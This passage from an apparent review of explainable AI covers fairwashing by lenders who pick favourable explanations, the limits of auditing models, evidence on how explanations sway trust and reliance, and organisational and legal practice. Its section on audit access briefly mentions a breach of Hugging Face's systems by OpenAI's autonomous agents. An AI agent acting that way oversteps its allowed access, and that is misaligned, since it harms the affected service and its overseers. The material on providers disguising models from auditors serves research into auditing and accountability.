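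A comparison group of doctors would also need to see misleading or random maps. If those doctors improved as much, the benefit would come from looking at the scan for longer rather than from anything the map revealed about the model. Hatherley and colleagues accept that more research must establish when explanations help, so the gain would have to recur across tasks and hospitals, with separate results for cases where the AI is wrong. To test functional understanding, doctors should predict the system's outputs on altered cases, including some where the explanation is known to fail, because a doctor who does well only on the easy cases has not learned when to overrule the system.

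## How the provider's choice of explanation shapes what is seen

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, such as debugging or scientific research, everyone involved wants the explanation that reveals most. The same is true of a doctor and the company that supplies a diagnostic system, since both want correct diagnoses. In an adversarial context, such as a lender refusing an applicant, the provider knows that the recipient may use the explanation to challenge the decision, and so has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest.

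According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), researchers who study recourse usually assume that applicants accept the decision as unproblematic and the recourse advice as faithful to the model. Yet lenders can use such advice to steer people's financial and educational choices.

### Choices an honest provider has to make

A lender that wants to be truthful still has to choose an explanation method and its settings, and the refused applicant's results differed with both. It also has to decide whom to compare the applicant with. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, quote official guidance on American credit law that allows two ways of finding the main reasons for a refusal. A lender can look for the features on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of all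 applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. In the loan example, the refused applicant falls equally far below the overall average on debt and on postcode. But the only people who just pass, with a score of exactly 0.5, have a high income, low debt and an unfavoured postcode. Compared with them, the applicant falls short only on debt, so the postcode doesn't appear among the reasons.

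Counterfactuals leave the most room for choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou compared the counterfactuals that different algorithms produced for one refused applicant in an Australian dataset. One algorithm changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features.

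The choice of model also affects the explanation. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals using an ensemble of decision trees, and for a typical person, fewer than half of them also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

### What useful advice leaves out

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind explanations that name a few features and omit the rest. The first is that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action. But someone who follows advice to earn more might change employers, which shortens their time in the current job and could lead to another refusal. The second is that the training data can put different features on a common scale. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, but neither figure measures how hard the change would be for the applicant.

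The third assumption is that following the advice affects only the loan, but someone who stays in a job to satisfy a lender might turn down one with better health insurance. The fourth is that the model will stay the same, respond in a consistent direction to each feature and give only yes-or-no answers. But lenders retrain their models, and they also set interest rates, so they have to choose which rate their advice aims at and could choose the one that earns them most. Günther and colleagues address part of this problem by asking whether advice still holds for someone who exceeds it, for example by saving more than the bank suggested.

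A lender could give an applicant better advice about what to change if it knew about their health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade their privacy. Without it, the lender has to guess which changes are easiest. Barocas and colleagues warn that advice about easy changes can conceal that the decision depended largely on something fixed, such as race.

A considerate lender would advise a refused applicant to pay off a debt, since that is usually easier than moving house. The advice would be truthful, but the applicant would not learn about the role of their postcode. That may not matter to someone who only wants the loan, but someone who wants to contest the refusal needs to know.

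### Fairwashing, and how common it is

The same sentence about debt would be fairwashing if the lender chose it to make a possibly unfair model appear fair, and the applicant cannot see why the lender chose it. Researchers have shown that unfair models can be given favourable explanations.

None of these authors measures how often providers misuse this freedom. Goethals and colleagues describe three motives for doing so: avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and increasing profit. To illustrate the risk, they imagine a rejected job applicant who learns that knowing Python would have secured an interview, and sees an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear how American lenders select the reasons they report.

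The closest thing to field evidence comes from advertising. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) cites a study by Andreou and colleagues, who found that Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular ads were incomplete and could mislead. The study does not establish that Facebook intended to mislead, and it is weak evidence about lenders. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues surveyed often chose between conflicting methods by personal habit, so some selection probably happens without any plan to deceive. The evidence shows that providers have the opportunity, and sometimes a motive, to select explanations that suit them, but not how many do so.

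### What applicants can check

Le Merrer and Trédan compare a refused applicant to a guest whom a nightclub bouncer turns away for wearing white shoes. The guest can confirm that the shoes are white and that the bouncer refused entry, but not whether other people in white shoes got in. They prove that one decision and its explanation can never show whether the provider relied on a feature the explanation does not mention, because some model that ignores the feature would have made the same decision in that case.

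Comparing several applicants can reveal that a lender uses a feature it has not disclosed. If two applicants match on every feature the lender admits to using but get different decisions, the lender must be using something else. In the loan example, applicants who differ only in postcode get different decisions for three of the four combinations of income and debt. Those with a high income and low debt get the loan regardless of postcode.

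Such pairs are much rarer in realistic models. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German credit data and exchanged sensitive details between real profiles. Exchanging four features at once (employment, sex/marital status, age and foreign status) changed 4.25% of decisions, while exchanging only sex/marital status changed 0.27%. They estimate that a user would need to test between 160 and 2,555 pairs of profiles, depending on the feature, to be 99% confident of detecting that the model relies on that feature. Although one such pair proves reliance, a user who finds none cannot rule it out, and a provider can block people who submit too many queries.

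Applicants could also pool their explanations. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, a group collects decisions and explanations from a random sample of people but cannot query the model about cases of its own choosing. Each explanation makes a claim about a region of similar people, so the group needs other members of that region to check it. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region and $\varepsilon$ the larger of the group's two error tolerances. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any checking procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations that it will misjudge at least a third of the time if the number of cases is

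$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The number of cases needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

This is manageable for the loan model. The anchor "high debt and unfavoured postcode" covers a quarter of applicants, so 400 pooled decisions would include about 100 that test it. But regions can shrink very quickly as the number of features $d$ grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple dataset in which a linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, that maximum coverage is less than one person in a billion.

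They conclude that people without access to the model cannot verify explanations of complex models with many features. Anchors explanations for simple tabular data can still be checked, and the result does not cover SHAP because SHAP values do not define a region. Passing the check would show only that the explanations match the model near each applicant, so a lender that selected among true explanations could pass easily.

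### Checking a surrogate for the whole model

A global surrogate can make a model look fairer than it is even if nobody intends this. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, study the gap between two groups' approval rates. Let $T$ be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and $F$ the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves. If both are the same for the two groups, their result implies

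$$\text{gap in the surrogate}=(T-F)\times\text{gap in the model}$$

Suppose a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other. A surrogate with $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$ approves 66% and 50%, so it shows a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 20. An honest surrogate of this kind always understates the gap unless it matches the model perfectly.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues compare how well the surrogate agrees with the model in each group, to separate this effect from deliberate fairwashing. A large difference is a warning sign, but the result depends on the threshold the auditor sets for it. For one model of the COMPAS data with a true gap of 0.214, a surrogate that showed no gap could still pass at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap a surrogate could show and still pass was 0.107. A stricter threshold catches more misleading surrogates but is more likely to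 flag ones built in good faith.

The auditor in this test already has the model's decisions and knows each person's group, so could measure the gap in those decisions without the surrogate. The test is useful for finding out whether the provider has misrepresented its model.

### When access to the model makes the explanation redundant

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions. Eight queries would reveal the lender's whole formula, including the effect of the postcode. With the source code and training data, the examiner could check that the lender had run its explanation method properly. Even then, the examiner could not show that debt was the correct feature to report, because no single correct explanation exists.

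*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows, however, that truthful explanations can save an auditor many queries. For a decision tree trained on credit data, its method needed 54 queries on average when the provider reported the tree's path for each decision, compared with 905 for random testing without explanations. If a model is linear, the nearest counterfactual for one input is enough to tell whether a given feature matters. But an auditor who wrongly assumed that the loan model was linear could conclude from the advice about debt that postcodes had no effect.

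The advantage disappears if the provider may lie. Ignoring constants, checking an anchor's precision to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 samples, while directly testing whether a feature changes at least 1% of decisions takes about 100 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing decisions without explanations when dishonesty is likely. They also note that no auditor can detect answers that come entirely from a different model, so a trusted third party may have to hold the real model.

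Explanations are thus redundant for an examiner who distrusts the provider and can query the model freely. They can still help when queries are limited and something guarantees that the explanations are true. The applicant, who usually has no access to the model, still needs advice on what to change.

### Remedies

A provider can guarantee that an explanation is genuine by fixing the method in advance. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a lender makes a cryptographic commitment to its model and LIME settings before any applications arrive. Each explanation then comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant verify, without seeing the model, that the lender followed the stated method. For neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

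The proof does not show that the method was a good choice. A lender could commit to settings that give applicants very little information and then follow them perfectly. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which methods providers should use in which situations. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their methods and settings, though they accept that some manipulation would still be possible.

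Independent access lets an auditor look beyond the explanation the provider chose, but the resources an auditor needs depend on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of small classifiers. More data and computing power did most to improve estimates of the gap between groups, while access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answers. An auditor who can only query the model may therefore measure unfairness but miss altered answers.

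Companies resist giving such access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's autonomous agents. Its three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, worked from seven questions agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved.

Providers could also report several explanations, as *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests. The refused applicant would then hear that either low debt or a favoured postcode would have been enough. But with more than 100 possible counterfactuals, somebody still has to choose which to include. Barocas and colleagues add that enough explanations would reveal the model, so companies that want to protect it are unlikely to offer that many.

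Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing, recommend testing a model's outputs for real groups of customers, such as by age band or location. They warn that explanation tools can mislead even when nobody intends them to. In the loan example, it is obvious from the decisions alone that the lender approves everyone in the favoured postcodes and a quarter of everyone else.

Such a test needs enough people in each group, and the lender may not record characteristics such as ethnicity. A difference in approval rates may also reflect differences in income or debt, so the tester has to compare applicants with similar finances before attributing the difference to the postcode.

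## What explanations do to people's trust and judgement

A lender's choice of explanation matters only if it changes what people think or do. Researchers test this by showing people a model's outputs with and without explanations. Their findings look contradictory, partly because they use "trust" for several outcomes.

### Trust, reliance, error detection and legitimacy

Suppose the lender's model recommends a decision on each application and a loan officer makes the final decision. If the officer tells a researcher that the model seems dependable, that is stated trust. Reliance is how often the officer follows the recommendations, and error detection is the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Perceived legitimacy, or acceptance of a decision as rightful, is separate from all three.

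Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust, and may trust a system only because it tends to agree with them. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, reports that researchers often measure reliance by what people do but usually measure trust by asking them, and that few use a standard scale. Researchers pay less attention to perceived legitimacy, though some ask participants whether a model is fair or biased, which is a related but narrower question.

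These measures show whether trust is warranted only if the researcher separates the model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 applications and the model is right about 80 of them.

| What the officer sees | Correct recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 56 | 14 | 62 |
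| With explanation A | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| With explanation B | 72 | 6 | 86 |

Explanation A makes the officer follow 90% of recommendations instead of 70%, and the increase is the same for right and wrong recommendations. The officer's accuracy rises by 12 percentage points because the model is usually right. If the model were right half the time, explanation A would leave the officer's accuracy at 50%. Only explanation B helps the officer tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

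A study that includes only correct AI advice cannot distinguish accurate judgement from willingness to follow the AI. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a clinical experiment from 2024, included only correct advice and acknowledges that following the AI and being accurate were therefore the same thing for its participants.

Many recent experiments ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

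$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\Pr(\text{final answer right}\mid\text{first answer wrong, advice right})$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\Pr(\text{final answer right}\mid\text{first answer right, advice wrong})$$

Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took this approach. Another ten used an older one, which counts any acceptance of a wrong recommendation as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone.

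*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows why both rates are needed. A language model's advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it did not. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it did not. Physicians therefore accepted both correct and wrong advice more often when it had a citation, as with explanation A. These figures compare different answers, so something other than the citations may explain part of the gap.

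### Irrelevant information and a discriminatory model

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether true but irrelevant information makes people accept an unfair model. They call such information trust junk, a term from earlier work by Wall and colleagues. Their model predicts whether candidates will pass the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass, regardless of grades. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

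The study had 83 online participants, not counting people who failed an attention check. Each judged whether eight candidates would pass. Correll and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

- The basic group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on the model's origin, which named a prestigious university.
- The accuracy group (27 people) also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
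- The full group (28 people) saw all of this, charts of the candidate's scores on each feature, and profiles of three similar candidates. The profiles gave real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide the pattern.

| Measure | Basic | Accuracy | Full | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (combined) | 69.5% (combined) | 82.6% | 14% |
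| Share of participants' errors made by following the model | 75.3% (combined) | 75.3% (combined) | 89.3% | 11% |
| Trust in the model (total rating) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 11% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (total rating) | 26.4 (combined) | 26.4 (combined) | 34.2 | 15% |
| Fairness with respect to race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 8% |

"Combined" marks a single average for the basic and accuracy groups. The last column is an effect size, the share of the variation between participants that their group accounts for. It is calculated from the F statistics that Correll and colleagues report, using the formula $2F/(2F+80)$.

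More information clearly raised agreement and stated trust. The second row adds little, because people who follow a model more often will make more of their mistakes by following it, even if their judgement is no worse. Separate acceptance rates for the model's right and wrong predictions would have been more informative.

The results on fairness were weaker. The groups differed in how racially fair they thought the model was, but not reliably in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the basic group raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. One participant called the model fair because it had "no racial or gender bias". Nobody worked out the rule, and only three people came close.

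The groups were small, and the full version combined several additions, so the study can't show which of them mattered. No group saw an explanation of how the model really worked. A faithful feature attribution would have shown that the model relied only on race and gender, and participants might have rejected it at once. The experiment shows that a provider can win support for a discriminatory model with accurate information, but not that LIME or SHAP would have the same effect.

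### Empty and misleading explanations

A placebic, or empty, explanation looks like a reason but contains no information. Earlier studies in psychology found that people comply more readily with a request that comes with a justification, even an empty one. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether empty explanations also affect trust in a program that recommends food. They divided 30 people into three groups, which saw real explanations, empty ones or none. They found that empty explanations could produce similar levels of trust to real ones. However, the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference.

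Later studies found the effect only under some conditions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises several of them. In one, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust when people thought a human had written them but not when they thought a machine had. Similarly, in a study of content moderation, empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. This last result is the most relevant to perceived legitimacy, and it goes against the idea that any reason makes an automated decision more acceptable.

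Shymanski and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, in which 189 people chose the best age for hypothetical people to claim a US state pension. Participants practised on ten scenarios and then did ten more without help. After each practice scenario, one group of 63 saw a real explanation, another saw an empty one and the third saw none. People who had seen real explanations made smaller errors in the test than people who had seen empty ones, and earned higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Yet participants rated the real and empty explanations as equally satisfying.

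The effect on errors was modest, with group membership explaining about 6% of the variation. The researchers wrote the explanations from a known pension calculator, so participants were learning a task rather than scrutinising a black box. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, because applicants could say they like a lender's explanations even if they learn nothing from them.

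John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical empirical study on black-box explanations in AI*, had reached a similar view using a representative panel of consumers. He found that post-hoc explanations tend to give partial and biased information about an algorithm, and that providers can use them to divert attention from what they withhold. He also argued that researchers should test what people do as well as ask for their impressions. The pension experiment supports this argument.

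Explanations can also raise trust in an unreliable system. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) reports an experiment with 162 people in which such a system performed a task whose results users could hardly check. Participants who saw potentially misleading explanations rated their trust significantly higher than those who saw only the predictions. Applicants and loan officers also rarely find out whether a prediction was right.

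People sometimes resist bad explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and showed some of them bogus explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. Participants tended to stick with their own intuition, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. In a master's thesis, Papenmeier found that a classifier's accuracy mattered more for trust than transparency did, and that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust. Even meaningful explanations did not lead users to trust a bad classifier. Users may have been able to see that the classifier was bad, which would explain why the result differs from that of the task people could hardly check.

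### When the explanation reveals the flaw

An explanation can also fail when it is informative. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested whether clinicians could catch a model's errors by reviewing its reasoning, as American regulators hoped. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half of them saw heat maps of the chest X-rays along with the model's predictions.

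The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
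| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference small enough to be chance. The maps correctly showed that the model was relying on areas outside the lungs. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone still has to infer that the model is using age.

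The experiment ran in 2022 and 2023, and later evidence also gives little support for adding heat maps to accurate predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted counterfactual images more than LIME. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

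### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it is less vulnerable to one unusual experiment. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the spread of individual results:

$$\text{standardised difference}=\frac{\text{mean with treatment}-\text{mean without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

They also report $I^2$, the percentage of variation between results that chance does not account for. A high $I^2$ means the pooled figure averages effects that really differ.

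*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies of stated or observed trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments on decisions with a right answer. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI.

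| Analysis | Comparison | Pooled effect (95% interval) | $I^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | Explainability and trust | Correlation of 0.20 (0.17 to 0.22) | 78% |
| Haag | AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Haag | AI advice with explanations against no advice | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 93% |
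| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 94% |

A correlation of 0.20 means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call this relationship moderate in some places and weak in others, and they give two different test statistics for the same estimate, which is reason for some caution about the exact figure. The correlation also doesn't distinguish trust in good models from trust in bad ones.

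In Haag's figures, people did much better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but most of the gain came from the advice. Adding explanations made a standardised difference of 0.09, which means that an average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who had only the advice. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, which Haag cites, found no significant effect from adding explanations.

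The true effect may be smaller than 0.09. Haag found an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no reliable difference, with effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Most of the experiments used post-hoc methods, so they cannot show whether interpretable models would help people more.

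Vaccaro and colleagues report a more favourable result for explanations. People gained more from AI, relative to working alone, in experiments where the AI provided explanations ($p=0.002$). This analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. The gain could come from greater compliance, since following an AI more often raises people's accuracy if the AI is better than they are. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, so they were presumably overruling good advice, accepting bad advice or both. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024, when most of the studies used older kinds of AI.

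### Explanations that reduce trust or reliance

Explanations can also lower trust, which is not always an improvement. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from software agents that choose actions based on stored beliefs and goals. Full explanations reduced people's trust compared with no explanation, even though the system was trustworthy. Contrastive explanations, which state why the agent did one thing instead of another, led to more trust than full ones. The paper suggests that full explanations may have been too long or complex. It also cites an earlier study in which people who received explanations were less likely to follow the system's recommendations.

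These results are evidence against the claim that explanations always make people more accepting. But a lender could respond by shortening its explanations until trust rose again. Lower trust helps people only when the outputs they distrust are bad.

Some methods do seem to improve how people rely on a model's advice. Raees and Papangelis list interventions that improved reliance, including second opinions, one kind of deductive explanation, and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Explanations that list important features or show similar examples had no effect. Of the studies they reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved reliance, five that it made reliance worse, and six that it had no clear effect. The successful methods mostly change how people engage with the advice, so asking a loan officer for a decision before showing the recommendation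 would probably help more than providing a list of SHAP values.

The claim that explanations help people notice unfairness has less support. In the bar exam experiment, the people with the least information noticed the most problems, and the clinicians mostly missed a bias that the heat maps pointed to. Both experiments showed people one case at a time. An explanation that showed decisions for matched pairs of candidates might do better, but neither experiment tested one.

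### Why explanations persuade

One proposed cause is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did this instead of evaluating each explanation's content. Correll and colleagues describe a related halo effect, in which people assume that a model is as good or bad as its explanation. Empty explanations, which look like explanations but have no content, test the competence account directly. If people trust them as much as real ones, content cannot be the reason. The mixed results suggest that appearance is sometimes enough to gain trust, but that people also consider who seems to be explaining.

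Another proposed cause is an illusion of understanding. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that people may believe they understand a model's logic when they don't. For example, an applicant who reads that low income and high debt led to a refusal might feel able to predict the lender's other decisions. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues that tested for this illusion with local explanations. People rated their own understanding of a model before and after taking a test, and their ratings fell.

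*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured how far feeling informed accounts for trust. The experiment had 128 participants, who rated their understanding and trust with and without explanations that a language model had written for XAI charts. The analysis splits the effect of the explanations on trust into the part that goes through perceived understanding and the part that does not:

$$\text{total effect}=\underbrace{0.239}_{\text{through perceived understanding}}+\underbrace{0.016}_{\text{direct}}$$

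The direct part was indistinguishable from zero, so nearly all of the increase went along with a feeling of understanding. This is the result expected under the illusion account, but it would also be expected if people really had understood the charts better. The experimenters also controlled only whether people saw explanations, not how well they felt they understood, so the link between that feeling and trust is a correlation.

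A third account treats over-reliance as a reasonable way to save effort. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $L$ the loss from accepting wrong advice and $c$ the effort of checking it. In the simplest case, it is worth checking the advice only if

$$pL>c$$

Raees and Papangelis describe evidence for this view. People over-rely less when a mistake would be serious, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when little depends on the answer, as in judging the mood of a tweet. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. A heat map of an X-ray hardly helps, because the clinician still has to work out what the highlighted area means. A citation should help more, provided people open and read it.

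Researchers can test the account only by varying the difficulty of the task or the reward for being right. *WebXAII* (2025), a software tool for running such experiments, describes five studies of over-reliance by Vasconcelos and colleagues. In the fifth, participants chose whether to see explanations, and their choice affected the task's difficulty and the reward for a correct answer. This design measures how much people value an explanation, which a survey question about satisfaction can't measure.

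A lender that wants its staff to catch errors would need a different remedy under each of the three accounts. If people respond to the appearance of competence, plainer explanations might help. If they overestimate their understanding, testing them on altered applications would correct this. If checking takes too much effort, the lender would have to give staff more time or make the relevant records easier to find. More than one of these causes can also be present at once, and an experiment that only compares people who see explanations with people who don't cannot separate them.

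### From online tasks to deployed systems

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI. Many of the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise. Someone who spends twenty minutes judging strangers' exam prospects for a small payment has little reason to examine the model closely. A loan officer who might lose their job over a bad decision has more reason to, but may have little time to do it with forty files to finish that day.

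Most experiments measure each decision separately and do not follow how people's reliance develops over time. Users of a deployed system may see the same model fail repeatedly and learn when to ignore it, or they may stop reading explanations that have become routine. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates do not cover long-term effects on learning, skills or an organisation's performance. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found 82 healthcare studies with real models and suitable participants, but they still think that explanation methods have yet to prove their value in practice.

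Most of these experiments also study people who use a model's advice to make a decision. Someone affected by a decision instead receives one explanation of a choice somebody else has already made, and cares about the result. Online survey participants who imagine being refused a loan may accept an explanation they would dispute if they needed the money. To measure perceived legitimacy, researchers would have to ask people who had actually been refused, and compare those who received explanations with those who did not.

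Such a study would also need refusals known to be wrong. Repayment records cannot identify these, but a lender could use files in which it later found a data error, such as a debt that belonged to someone else. If explanations help applicants judge a decision, they should make people with errors in their files more likely to contest it, but not people with correct files. If both groups complained less, the explanations would have made the lender's decisions more acceptable without helping anyone find the mistakes.

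## How organisations and the law use explanations

A study of refused applicants would need lenders that send them explanations, but the available evidence suggests that organisations mostly share the results of explanation methods only with their own staff. EU and US law nevertheless gives applicants a right to reasons. The rules differ on how closely the reasons must match the model and who can check them.

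### Who receives explanations inside organisations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Some twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how organisations used them. The most common recipients were engineers, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. Nobody reported deploying a global explanation. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments:

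| Field | Model's purpose | Explanation | Recipients | How the organisation judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
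| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Content moderation | Sentiment analysis | Feature attribution | Engineers | Norm |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers | Norm |
| Content moderation | Object detection | Adversarial perturbation | Engineers | Norm |

A norm measures size, such as how far an altered input is from the original.

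None of these recipients is the person the decision is about. The loan officers, risk analysts and moderators received attributions that their organisations judged by completeness. Every correctly computed SHAP explanation is complete, so completeness does not show that a loan officer will draw true conclusions about the model. Only the organisation with the smile detector tested its explanations for faithfulness.

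Engineers mainly checked whether the features with the largest attributions made sense. Organisations generally treated domain experts' opinions as the correct answer, and some had an expert review explanations before users saw them. When an explanation conflicts with the expert's opinion during debugging, the engineer has something to investigate. But using experts' opinions to decide which explanations users see favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

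Interviewees also had practical reasons for not showing explanations to users. Some explanations take too long to compute while a customer waits, realistic counterfactuals are hard to find, and an explanation can help someone reconstruct private training data.

Explanations are also meant for compliance staff. In financial companies, risk and legal teams audit every model before deployment, and data scientists hoped explanations would help show that a model was sound. An auditor might change an input slightly and treat a large jump in the output as a sign of instability. One company wanted to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another wanted help with answering complaints. These teams had not yet adopted the methods. Among those that had, one scientist said that superiors had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes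 became a checkbox.

The interviews took place before language models became common, and most of the organisations that described deployments belonged to one network, the Partnership on AI. Newer evidence is limited but supports the same conclusion. *Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) cites Okolo and Lin's study of twelve practitioners working on social-good projects in the Global South. Many of those who used explanation methods did so mainly to help them publish papers.

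Jin and colleagues also describe showing neurosurgeons heat maps from a system that grades brain tumours. One surgeon said that someone who asks what makes a car move should be told "press the accelerator", but that the heat maps were more like a picture of the dashboard with some red on the accelerator and some on various buttons. Researchers continue to produce this kind of explanation. Jin and colleagues cite a review of 312 papers that proposed explanation methods, in which the three most common formats were all types of feature attribution.

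Jin and colleagues trace the problem to an imbalance of power in AI development. They think explanations should mainly serve people without technical training, because engineers are more likely to have a conflict of interest when the technical sector itself needs oversight. This is a good reason not to count debugging as accountability. Neither study measures how many refused applicants receive reasons derived from LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search rather than a standard letter.

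### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

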